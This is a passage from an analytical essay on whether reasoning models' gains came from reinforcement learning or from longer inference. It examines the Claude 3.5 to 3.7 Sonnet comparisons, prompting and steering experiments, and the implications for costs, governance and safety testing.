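The borrowed tokens also nearly doubled the number of tokens generated at inference. Answers averaged 3,248 tokens from the base model alone and 6,217 from the mixed decoder, close to the RL model's 6,504. About 250 tokens in a typical mixed answer came from the RL model, and the base model wrote the rest.

This makes the 90.5% harder to interpret. The borrowed tokens may have improved the reasoning directly or just kept the base model working for longer. Total token count can't be the whole explanation, since a majority vote over 16 base-model answers used far more tokens than one mixed answer and still did worse. But the vote didn't test one longer chain. A useful control would make the base model continue to about 6,200 tokens without any borrowed tokens, much as s1's method does with its own model. The rules for inserting "Wait" come closest, but they interrupted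 solutions partway through, whereas s1's method acts when the model tries to stop.

Answer length also affects comparisons of coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixed decoder solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the RL model is statistically significant, and the two write answers of similar length. This suggests that a decoder can keep RL's useful choices without all of RL's loss of variety. The lead over the base model disappears when the two use about the same number of tokens. The mixed decoder uses roughly as many tokens in 128 attempts as the base model does in 256, and with those attempts it solves 61.0% of the problems, compared with 61.6% for the base model.

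The mixed decoder is not a substitute for RL, because it needs an RL-trained model. It also runs that model at every step, so it takes more compute than using the model alone. The models tested are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the limit of 8,192 tokens is tight for the RL model. With a higher limit, RL might add a larger gain that takes more choices borrowed from the RL model to reproduce.

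### The first word

Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, requires no second model. It raised the score to 13.2%, recovering 35% of the RL gain, but this estimate is uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues forced "Alright, I", which is how the RL model usually continues, the score was 11.6%, or 17% of the gain. The base model's score also varied between 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

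In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They made the base model Olmo-3-7B start every answer with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". Its MATH-500 score rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above its RL-trained version's 75%. Starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B from 72% to 87%, again about the level of an RL-trained version. They chose these openings without using correct answers, by looking for ones that made the model's repeated attempts agree.

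Easier problems can't fully explain the difference from Zhang and colleagues, because Qwen3-14B also matched its RL version on the 2024 AIME. The token limit may matter more, since Wang and colleagues allowed 31,744 tokens per answer. Their Qwen3-14B comparison model was also trained with only 300 steps of RL on MATH problems, which makes it easier to match than a model trained for 460 steps on a harder collection.

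The "Okay" opening lengthened Olmo's answers from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so this small change also came with more inference. Wang and colleagues checked whether the extra length explained the higher accuracy. Some other openings produced answers about twice as long as the "Okay" answers but scored below the unprompted model. When they cut all answers off at the same number of tokens, the "Okay" answers were more accurate at every limit from 1,000 tokens up, so the opening improved the reasoning as well as lengthening it.

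The effect seems to come from the training data. After the main part of its pre-training, Olmo went through a stage called mid-training, and "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the data for that stage. Wang and colleagues ran a shorter version of this stage with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout. When answers started with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. If reasoning models wrote those traces, as seems likely, Olmo had already learned from the output of RL-trained models before its own RL began, much as s1 did. Its success with one opening is then weak evidence about what a model could do without any direct or indirect influence from RL. Mid-training can't explain the whole effect, however, because "Okay" already helped somewhat before that stage.

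### Knowing how and knowing when

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered the base model's activations instead of changing its words. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's activations that makes that kind of step more likely. The base model then writes the answer, and wherever the two models disagree on the next token, the reasoning model's activations determine which direction to apply.

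For four models trained by RL from a base model, steering the base model on roughly 5% to 12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the gain on three mathematics benchmarks. For four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, steering recovered only 11%. The two 32-billion-parameter models, one from each group, both start from Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 61% on MATH500. Steering raised that score to 81.8% with guidance from the RL-trained model and to 66.4% with guidance from the imitation model, although both guiding models score above 95% themselves.

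Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while imitation also teaches new ones. The claim about imitation is less secure, because they acknowledge that their steering directions may be worse at capturing what imitation teaches. It also fits poorly with s1, where 1,000 examples, nearly half of them with wrong answers, were enough to bring out long reasoning. The imitation models' scores are also surprisingly high for a 2,048-token limit, when a similar model did so badly under a 3,000-token limit in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

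The first half has better support. Applying the directions at random positions recovered 28% of the gain for the 32-billion-parameter model and none for a 1.5-billion-parameter one, compared with about 77% for the full method. The overlap check in the AIME example fits the same description. But "when" has to include which kind of step to take and, in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, thousands of small changes of wording. A trained model made those decisions in both cases, and fixed rules or random choices did much worse.

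Learning when to check a result or try another approach is also much of what a model needs to use a long chain of thought, so this account of RL agrees with the training claim even if the base model already had every individual skill. The 2,048-token limit leaves that part of the argument largely untested because it excludes the long chains where these decisions would matter most.

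## Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet: dividing one gain between two causes

Researchers who borrow tokens from an RL-trained model, or steer a base model's activations, need access to both models, but outsiders usually have only published scores for commercial models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, is a convenient case because the same weights can run at many inference budgets. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains that users can switch the thinking on or off and developers can set a "thinking budget". *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* quotes a passage of the system card in which Anthropic says it used RL to train the model to think this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a plausible baseline from before that training.

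Two analyses used the same public scores for these models. One credited training with about half of the improvement, and the other credited it with as little as 8%.

### Converting the gain into pre-training compute

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg published Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They asked how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2x, as Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains, means that a new method gets the same result with half the compute. The calculation has three steps:

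1. Take a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute.
2. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
3. Divide that by the compute that went into the ordinary model.

Suppose the curve passes through 50% at the ordinary model's compute and 70% at ten times as much. If the reasoning model scores 70%, the gain is 10x, though nobody spent the extra compute. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, and they point out that some of the hypothetical training runs would need more text than exists.

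They estimated a gain of about 9x for o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. They also used MATH level 5, a subset of the MATH problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME. Estimates for the Claude models ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x, and those for the OpenAI models were broadly similar. They think this improvement is plausibly bigger than the one from the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, at least on these benchmarks.

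Ho and Berg calculated the gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet once with 3.7 Sonnet's thinking switched off and again at three thinking budgets. The gain without thinking is the factor due to training, and dividing the gain with thinking by it gives the factor due to longer thinking. The two factors were roughly equal, so a total gain of 10x would be about 3.2x from training multiplied by 3.2x from thinking.

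A single number describes the improvement poorly because the gain varies widely between tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a software innovation as reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability by some factor. With the largest thinking budget, 3.7 Sonnet's factor was four times higher on Mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

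They also warn that the method may underestimate the gain because it ignores progress in pre-training. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better pre-training methods, so some of the improvement from better methods is probably attributed to compute. That makes the fitted curve too steep, so the extra compute needed to match the reasoning model's score looks smaller than it is.

### Comparing scores at equal token counts

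Two months later, Ord plotted the same benchmark scores against the number of output tokens, on a logarithmic axis, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. The points for 3.7 Sonnet lie close to a straight line, and the point for 3.5 Sonnet lies slightly below it. Ord measures the boost from RL as the vertical distance from 3.5 Sonnet's point up to the line. He attributes the rest of the improvement, the rise along the line, to inference.

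| Benchmark | RL boost (points) | Inference gain (points) | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The inference gain took up to 30 times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet used on MATH level 5, and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond.

Ord acknowledges that some of the 92% comes from fitting a straight line. Scores on Mock AIME start near zero, where a real curve has to flatten out. A straight line keeps falling, so it predicts too low a score for 3.7 Sonnet at small token counts and makes the RL boost look too small. When Ord fitted S-shaped curves instead, the boost was still much smaller than the inference gain.

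Large budgets could cause an error in the other direction. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares 19 open models and finds that accuracy climbs with the logarithm of inference compute and then levels off, earlier on easy tests than on hard ones. If 3.7 Sonnet's scores had begun to level off at its largest budgets, a straight line through them would be too flat and would exaggerate the RL boost. This evidence is only indirect because each point in the comparison is a different model.

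### Why the answers differ

The two analyses disagree mostly because they count different things as training. Ho and Berg count the whole gain from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched off. They acknowledge that 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet in that mode, and Ord counts the benefit of those extra tokens as inference. The order of the changes can't explain the disagreement, because both analyses change the training first and the thinking budget second.

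Ord's line gives a rough idea of how much this matters. On MATH level 5, using 30 times the tokens adds 28 points, or about 19 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling the tokens adds 5.7 points and tripling them adds 9.0. If those points count as training, training's share rises from 6 points out of 34 to between 12 and 15, or 34% to 44%. On GPQA Diamond, the same adjustment puts training's share between half and two-thirds. This assumes that 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off lies on the line, but it suggests that the two analyses differ much less about Claude than their headline figures do.

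The size of the RL boost is uncertain because it depends on an extrapolation. 3.7 Sonnet's answers were on average at least twice as long as 3.5 Sonnet's, so Ord had to extrapolate its score at 3.5 Sonnet's length. His line for MATH level 5 falls by 6 to 9 points over the extrapolated range, at least as much as the entire boost.

The units differ too. Ord adds percentage points, while Ho and Berg multiply factors of compute. If their S-shaped curve is a plain logistic one running from 0% to 100%, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount, so splitting the compute is equivalent to splitting the change in log odds. If 3.5 Sonnet had started at 5% on Mock AIME, Ord's gains would raise the score to 9% with RL and then to 54% with longer thinking. RL would account for 8% of the points gained but about 20% of the change in log odds, because it would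 multiply the odds by 1.9 and longer thinking would multiply them by 11.9.

### The score nobody measured

Neither analysis has a score for 3.5 Sonnet with a large inference budget. In Ord's figures for MATH level 5, 3.7 Sonnet is 6 points above 3.5 Sonnet's normal score at the same length and 34 points above it with 30 times the tokens. If 3.5 Sonnet would have gained x points from 30 times the tokens, the interaction is 34 − 6 − x, or 28 − x, and RL's share of the 34 points depends on both x and the order of the changes.

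| x (points) | RL share, training changed first | RL share, budget changed first | RL share, interaction split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 100% | 59% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 44% |
| 20 | 18% | 41% | 29% |
| 28 | 18% | 18% | 18% |

Counting RL's contribution first, as Ord does, gives it 18% of the gain whatever x is. Counting it second could give it anything from 18% to 100%. Ord's own account, that RL unlocked the longer chains, implies that x is small. If 3.5 Sonnet couldn't use such chains, nearly all of the 34 points would be lost without RL. Ord's 82% is a reasonable estimate of how much of the gain users have to pay for in tokens, which was his main concern, but it doesn't measure how much of the gain they could have had without RL.

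There is also a theoretical reason to expect a larger x. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats search at inference and RL training as two ways of using compute to reach the same posterior, an improved distribution over solutions. Search approximates that distribution separately for each question, while training builds it into the weights. If the two were perfect substitutes, 3.5 Sonnet could match 3.7 Sonnet given enough inference compute, but the theory doesn't establish whether 30 times the tokens would be close to enough.

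### Filling the cell with votes

Anthropic published a partial answer before 3.7 Sonnet existed. Its *Model Card Addendum* for the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet reports scores on the 2024 AIME of 16.0% with one answer and 27.6% with a majority vote over 64. For 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, R&D World reports scores of 61.3% and 80.0%. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* attributes the 80.0% to parallel thinking with a 64,000-token budget.

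The improvement from 16.0% to 61.3% is 45.3 points, close to the 49 points that Ord divided on Mock AIME. If the inference budget is increased first and used for a vote among the old model's answers, inference accounts for 11.6 points, or 26% of the total, and the new model for the other 74%. With the order Ord used, inference accounted for 92% of the gain on a very similar test. The vote also gave 3.5 Sonnet a generous token budget, since 64 answers use about 64 times as many tokens as one, roughly twice the increase Ord found on MATH level 5.

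Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the original June 2024 version scored 59.4% on GPQA Diamond with one answer and 67.2% with a vote over 32 answers. That 7.8-point gain is about a third of the 24 points that Ord divided. The comparison is inexact because this was an earlier version of the model and the voting runs included five worked examples in the prompt.

Voting probably understates what 3.5 Sonnet could have done with the extra tokens, since a better way of choosing among its answers might have picked the correct one more often. So these results are better treated as a rough lower bound on x.

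### Filling it with one long chain

The most literal test would make 3.5 Sonnet write a single chain 30 times as long as usual. Budget forcing could do this by adding "Wait" when the model tries to stop, but *Continually self-improving AI* used it only after training s1 on reasoning data. A model without that training might repeat itself or abandon a correct answer. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" into a small base model's solutions by a fixed rule, the model's score fell by more than half.

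If 3.5 Sonnet did worse with the forced chain than with its normal answer, x would be negative, and changing the budget first would put RL's share above 100%. That would be consistent with the training claim, but it would be hard to tell whether the model lacked the skill to reason at length or the forcing had spoiled solutions it could have finished. Small changes in the method could also affect the result a lot, as they did when Wang and colleagues made Olmo begin its answers with "Okay".

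A fairer test would try several ways of using the same number of tokens with 3.5 Sonnet, including voting among answers, revising them, and writing long chains of thought with different openings. The researchers would pick the best method on one set of questions and measure it on another, then do the same for 3.7 Sonnet. The result would show what a user could have got from the old model with the same number of tokens, which is more useful than knowing how it performs with one awkward instruction.

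### Whether 3.5 Sonnet was the base model

Both analyses assume that Anthropic made 3.7 Sonnet by adding reasoning training to the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and Berg find this plausible because Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* describes the model in standard mode as "an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet".

The models also appear to differ in their training data. Anthropic gives April 2024 as the knowledge cutoff for 3.5 Sonnet, while Vals AI (2025), which tests models independently, lists October 2024 for 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic must have trained 3.7 Sonnet on newer text, either by continuing to train the old model or by training a new one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from causes other than RL.

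Ord argues that an error here would only strengthen his conclusion. If better pre-training raised 3.7 Sonnet's scores at every length, it would explain part of the 6-point boost on MATH level 5, so the boost from RL would be even smaller.

That works if better pre-training helps equally at every length. But better pre-training might also make long chains of thought more productive, as DeepSeek's unsuccessful RL runs on smaller models suggest. If it supplied 3 of the 6 points in the RL boost and 14 of the 28 in the inference gain, the gain left for RL and inference would be half as large, but inference's share would still be 82%. Ord's percentage would be too high only if pre-training had contributed proportionally more to the inference gain than to the RL boost. In any of these cases, both analyses would overstate the total gain from reasoning training.

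Other developers' models are no easier to compare. Ho and Berg had too few data points to fit a curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok. They also note that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from the outputs of an early version of R1, so it isn't a clean example of a model from before reasoning training.

### Reinforcement learning without thinking tokens

A developer can avoid guessing about the base model by training several versions of one model. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They studied facts that follow from a model's training data but aren't stated in it. For example, a model that has learned that dogs are a type of mammal may not list dogs when asked for types of mammal.

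The model was fine-tuned on documents about invented categories, so it couldn't already know the answers. Some versions then had RL that rewarded correct answers but allowed no reasoning tokens. The thinking version first learned from a few chains of thought by a more capable teacher model, then had RL while writing its own. Another group of models had extra training documents that explicitly stated some of the implied facts, followed by RL without reasoning tokens.

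RL without thinking improved the models' answers significantly, so there was an RL boost in Ord's sense. Thinking added much more on questions that require combining facts, such as working out that dogs are warm-blooded because they are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. On these, the thinking model did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. Chaudhry and colleagues also tested a second set of invented categories that the models had read about but that were not used in the RL. The thinking model did about as well as before, while the extra documents no longer gave any advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

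Thinking helped less when the model had to reverse a single fact. In one test, the model had learned descriptions of fictional celebrities from their names and had to supply the name from the description. Ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts. The thinking model couldn't recall a name directly from a description either, but it sometimes succeeded by using the extra tokens to recall names one after another and check each person's description. Asked about a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it went through 22 other people before reaching Dominic Mullins. Its accuracy with one attempt was still low, and it remained well behind the model with the documents in its prompt.

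This design has an advantage over the Claude data because Chaudhry and colleagues trained the comparison models specifically to answer without thinking. Anthropic also trained 3.7 Sonnet to think at length, so its score with thinking switched off may understate what RL aimed at short answers could achieve.

However, like the Claude comparison, the experiment has no score for long thinking without the additional reasoning training. The researchers could have measured this by letting the fine-tuned version think at length before that training, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was already a reasoning model. The comparison is also complicated because only the thinking version learned from the teacher's examples. The missing score may not be negligible. Chaudhry and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which encouraging a model to think greatly improved pass@k on questions about single facts, with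 no additional training.

### Later models and longer tasks

Splits of this kind are hard to find for 2026 models. Ord explains that one reason is that comparing successive public models would credit RL with every other improvement between them. Measuring what thinking adds within one model is much easier.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that each draw on several kinds of thinking, does this for current models. It treats each model at each thinking level as a separate test-taker and estimates their abilities on a common scale. Moving from low to medium thinking added 0.42 on spatial and intuitive tasks but only 0.17 on tasks about satisfying constraints. On the simplest scale of this kind, those gains multiply the odds of success by about 1.5 and 1.2. Moving from medium to high added only 0.12 to 0.13 on the spatial tasks and 0.21 on the constraint tasks. The value of extra inference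 therefore depends on the task and on how much the model is already thinking. Even a complete set of four scores would give a split for only one pair of budgets on one test.

The choice of what to hold fixed matters more once models take on longer work. In a reply to Ord, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing models at the same cost relative to what a person would charge for the task. On a fixed exam, this agrees with Ord's approach, because the human cost of each question stays the same while the model uses 30 times as many tokens. But if a newer model uses ten times as many tokens on a job that would take a person ten times as long, its cost relative to human labour hasn't changed, assuming the same price per token. By Redwood's definition, the ability to do that job didn't come from inference scaling, so shares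 calculated from MATH or the AIME can't simply be applied to progress on longer tasks.

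## Three answers to what was new, and what follows from each

Knowing exactly how much each cause contributed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain would not settle which cause was new. People who built reasoning models, or wrote about them early, have given three answers: the use of inference compute, the RL training, and the way RL made long chains of thought productive. They disagree less than it seems, because "new" can mean new in any field, new for language models, or new only in degree.

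| | New anywhere? | New for language models? | New in degree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inference compute per question | No, chess programs searched before each move | No, repeated sampling and voting worked by 2022 | Yes, in the length of a single chain |
| RL that rewards correct results | No, AlphaGo Zero learned from wins and losses | Not entirely, since AlphaCode's fine-tuning used an RL algorithm | Yes, in the scale of the training |
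| RL that teaches a model how to use more inference | Partly, since people wrote the search procedures of game programs | Probably | Yes, in range of subjects |

### Inference compute as the new resource

Brown titles a slide in a 2026 Stanford lecture "Reasoning Models: A New Dimension for Scaling". He notes that training costs had grown rapidly, while asking ChatGPT a question without reasoning still cost less than a penny, which left a lot of room to spend more on each question. He then asks whether there is a general way to scale inference compute in language models, and discusses prompted chains of thought and majority voting before turning to o1. So he knows that people had used extra inference compute before, and he claims that o1 provided a general way to scale it.

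Brown gave the same account soon after o1's launch, in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. He repeated his 2023 point that the methods game programs used to think for longer were specific to their domains. The o1 team wanted a language model to notice mistakes and try other approaches, and discussed at length how to achieve this. At some point they decided to let the model think for longer, at least as a baseline, and Brown says these abilities appeared "almost emergently". Lightman recalls that Brown kept asking why they didn't let the model think for longer, and that it got better whenever they did.

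Ryan Kidd's *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, posted in the weeks after OpenAI announced o3, also treats inference as the new paradigm. Kidd claims that using more compute at run-time "reliably improves model performance". He concedes that chains of thought, even with RL, were not new technology, and suggests this as one reason forecasts barely moved. The Metaculus forecast for strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) had come forward by only about a year, to mid-2031. So the new development, in his view, was how dependable the method had become.

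The hardest objection is that o1's way of thinking may be less general than Brown suggests. Brown says that longer thinking helps most when a solution is hard to find but easy to recognise, as in a Sudoku, and that two years of thought wouldn't help anyone recall the capital of Bhutan. He thinks this is a big part of why o1 improved most in science and mathematics. A commenter under Kidd's post argued that most tasks have nothing like the rules of Go for judging the result, and that even in mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is valid but not that it is worth proving. The commenter expected the approach to level off and skill at coding to transfer poorly to tasks like booking plane tickets.

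Brown's slides contain a partial reply. By his account, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, and by 2026 models inside larger software systems worked for days or weeks. That is strong evidence against an early plateau but weaker evidence of generality, since the Olympiad is also mathematics. Epoch AI adds that much of the work since o3 has applied RL to areas beyond mathematics and code. If each new area needs its own training before longer thinking improves results, the generality comes at least partly from the training.

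### The training as the new part, with ordinary text generation

In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (Interconnects, 2024), Nathan Lambert argues that o1 may do nothing unusual when it answers. Many people had assumed that it ran some kind of search, partly because of Brown's work on games. Lambert had made a similar guess in an earlier post, that OpenAI rewarded each step of reasoning during training and that a verifier then compared possible next steps while o1 answered.

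In his later article, Lambert argues for doing without both. On this account, o1 writes one long chain of thought, token by token, like any other language model, and search happens only in training, when RL tries out many chains. He thinks a tree search like AlphaZero's would be very hard to build for language, because it isn't clear how a model could reliably write one step at a time while branching and having each branch checked. He had also seen something similar in his own work on Tulu 3, an openly documented model. When his team ran RL on checkable answers for much longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain.

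OpenAI's chart of accuracy against inference compute seems to count against him, because it suggests that OpenAI had some way to set how long the model searched. Lambert shows how the same chart could come from ordinary sampling:

1. Draw many answers to every test question.
2. Sort the answers into groups by the number of tokens the model happened to use, making sure that each question has enough answers in each group.
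3. Plot the accuracy of each group against its token count.

If OpenAI did this, the chart is weaker evidence for the inference claim than it looks. A model might sometimes find a slow, sound method and otherwise make a quick guess. Its longer answers would then be more accurate, but making it spend longer on a guess may not help at all. s1 avoids this problem by using budget forcing to lengthen or shorten chains deliberately.

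DeepSeek later showed that Lambert's simple recipe can work. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards only for correct results and proper formatting, and the model still learned to write long chains. This doesn't prove that OpenAI did the same. Lambert himself thought that OpenAI also used other models to find where a failed chain went wrong and to write a next step from which o1 could continue. Some of OpenAI's headline scores also used selection from outside the model, such as the 93% on the AIME from choosing among 1,000 answers.

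One reply in a LessWrong discussion of scaling laws for reasoning models, *What do people mean when they say that o1 and o3 have …*, makes a milder case for training: "the method is new but not the trend". The writer argues that RL produces a model that does better at a fixed inference budget, as training for longer or using better algorithms always has.

Even the method was only partly new, because developers had used RL on language models for years. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they reward responses that people prefer. Lambert replies that RLHF mostly controlled style. About 80% of the preference data for Meta's Llama 3.1 was general chat, so it contained little information about whether the reasoning was right. He believes OpenAI trained o1 on a large set of problems whose answers a program could check, and scaled up the training far beyond what others had done.

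A harder objection is that RL may have added little that wasn't already in the base model. Ord found only a small gain at a fixed length for Claude, Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their RL-trained versions when given hundreds of attempts, and Wang and colleagues matched some RL-trained models by choosing a good opening word. The LessWrong writer's partial reply is that random typing would also match o3 eventually, given a perfect checker, so what matters is the cost. The writer guesses that o1 would need an impractically large budget to reach some of o3's scores. This is plausible for long tasks, where small errors at each step multiply, but the supporting chart compares only the cost and performance of released models, and no one ran o1 at such budgets.

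### RL that made long chains productive

Ord holds that the new development was RL making larger amounts of inference compute useful. In his early essays he already saw this as RL's main role, and his analysis of Claude led him to keep that view. In his November 2025 paper on RL scaling, he goes further and suggests that longer chains of thought may be RL's "most important legacy" for language models. Epoch AI disputes his forecast about costs but agrees on this point.

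Lightman's recollections in the interview with Sequoia Capital fit this answer best. He had spent most of two and a half years trying to improve OpenAI's models at mathematics, and had come to doubt that a model that predicts one token at a time would ever backtrack. Then the team trained a model with the new method, and it beat every specialised system they had built for mathematics. When it got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong and went back. Brown remembers the same period as when the team let the model think for longer. Neither of them separates the training from the extra thinking, as one would expect if the gain depended on both.

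This answer predicts a positive interaction between RL and inference, but most of the complete comparisons available don't show one. The interaction was negative in poker and in the pass@k results from Yue and colleagues, and Jones's exchange rate for Hex implies an interaction near zero. A defender can fairly reply that these experiments varied search or the number of attempts, while the claim is about one long chain. But the claim then depends on cases such as Claude, where the base model's score at a large budget is missing, and on the audio models, which performed best with chains of at most a few dozen tokens.

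The combination may also have been a one-time event. The comparison of o1 with o3 suggested this, and Ord notes that on the ARC-AGI leaderboard, too, the slope of performance against inference compute usually stays the same across new generations of reasoning models. If so, the combination better explains how ordinary models became reasoning models than how reasoning models have improved since.

### Paying once or paying every time

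In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord writes the compute that an AI system uses over its lifetime roughly as

total ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in pre-training, d the number of questions people ask and I the number of tokens per answer. Constant factors are left out. RL adds to the middle term, which doesn't grow with use. Longer thinking raises I, and so multiplies the last term.

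With his rough figures for a model like GPT-4 (D = 10¹³ and I = 10³), answering questions overtakes pre-training in total compute after 10 billion questions. If answers become 30 times as long, it takes only about 330 million. But a user with one very important question could have the model write a trillion tokens without adding much to the model's lifetime compute. Heavy inference therefore adds little to that total when used for a few questions, but a great deal when offered as a standard service.

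The three answers imply different costs for developers and users. If most of the gain came from RL at a fixed output length, everyone would get the better model at about the old price. If it came from inference, users would have to pay for the extra compute on every question. If RL was needed to make long chains useful, the developer has to pay for the RL first, and users still have to pay for the chains.

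Ord thinks this changes who gets the best answers. Andy Warhol remarked that a rich person can't buy a better Coke than anyone else, and Ord says AI assistants used to be like that, since about a dollar a day bought everyone the same quality. Then OpenAI began charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference. Pre-training never made this kind of difference possible, because a bigger model costs more on every question, easy or hard.

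Epoch AI's main reply is that prices fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. A task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it might cost $500 two years later. At those rates, someone who can afford only a tenth of the top price would wait 12 to 17 months for the same result. Falling prices make the inequality much less severe for a student who wants help with calculus, but they help less in a contest such as finding security flaws, where being a year late can mean losing.

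Relying on inference instead of pre-training could also make the first human-level systems much more expensive to run. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord supposes that such a system needs 10,000 times GPT-4's pre-training compute. If developers get the same ability from inference instead, he says, work that would have cost $1 an hour might cost $10,000. His estimate is roughly consistent with the rule of thumb in the Forethought essay, which treats each order of magnitude of inference as equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, so matching ten times the pre-training takes about 27 times the inference. A model with ten times the pre-training would also have about three times the parameters and cost three times as much to run, so the inference route is about 8.5 times as expensive per use. Over the four tenfold increases in Ord's example, it becomes about 5,000 times as expensive.

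High running costs would also limit how many copies could work at once. Kidd discusses a scenario from Holden Karnofsky in which whoever trains the first human-level AI can use the same chips to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Kidd finds this much less plausible if each task costs $3,000, as some of o3's ARC-AGI puzzles did. One commenter replied that a leading company could still switch its development chips to inference and run many very fast systems. Falling prices would also weaken the protection, so expensive inference would mostly delay large-scale use rather than prevent it.

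### Which input has to keep growing

If inference compute drives progress, forecasters should watch how much people are willing to spend per task and how many chips are available. Brown thinks inference compute can still be pushed much further, and asks what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or for new life-saving drugs. In the Sequoia Capital interview he also acknowledged diminishing returns. Given unlimited time, a program could go through every possible proof in Lean until it found the right one, so a method that improves with compute may still be unaffordable.

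If RL drives progress, the important inputs are RL compute and problems with checkable answers. Ord expects the compute to run out first. He estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. Starting from Grok 4, whose RL already used about as much compute as its pre-training, this would mean replacing each of its 200,000 GPUs with five data centres the size of xAI's Colossus, and using five years of the world's electricity. The millionfold estimate depends on RL having half the slope of inference. If better methods have doubled RL's slope, as Epoch AI's example from Khatri and colleagues would allow, the same jump takes about a thousandfold increase, which is still far beyond a normal increase in spending.

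Training problems may be scarce as well. A commenter under Kidd's post suspected that people had written most of o1's training questions and answers. If so, RL could improve a model only somewhat beyond the problems people can write answers for, and the model might never solve problems a thousand times harder. Formal mathematics is a partial exception, because a proof checker can verify a proof that nobody has found before.

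In a comment on the same post, the writer Gwern argued that inference and RL aren't really separate inputs, because much of the purpose of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. When o1 eventually finds a right answer, the developer can remove the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution. Extra search at inference raises scores at once but "asymptotes hard", so it is better to use its results to train a smarter model, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. A company that believed this might keep its most expensive models private and sell cheaper ones trained on their output.

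Ord examines this possibility in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a revised version of his governance essay. It would apply AlphaGo Zero's training loop to language models, training each new model to give its predecessor's best answers without the extra inference. If this worked well, progress could speed up a lot, and inference would become a one-time training cost for the developer. It could fail, he says, if each round needs a larger model or takes too long, or if the gains stop early or stay within mathematics and code. By October 2025 nobody had publicly made the full cycle work for language models, and Ord thought this should give people pause.

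This would be the hardest case for outside forecasters to follow, because they could infer little about the compute going into private models from the token prices and answer lengths of public ones. Ord points out that the EU's AI Act counts inference used in training towards its compute threshold, but requires oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market. He therefore recommends that companies disclose the capabilities of their internal systems and their near-term plans to improve them.

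### Testing a model whose ability depends on the budget

More thinking can change what a model is able to do without changing its weights. This is a problem for safety tests, which try to establish whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Brown says that evaluators usually run these tests for less than $100, whereas a state could easily spend $10 million on inference. That is more than 100,000 times as much, a wider range than most of the charts discussed so far cover. He recommends that evaluators estimate how performance would continue to rise at larger budgets.

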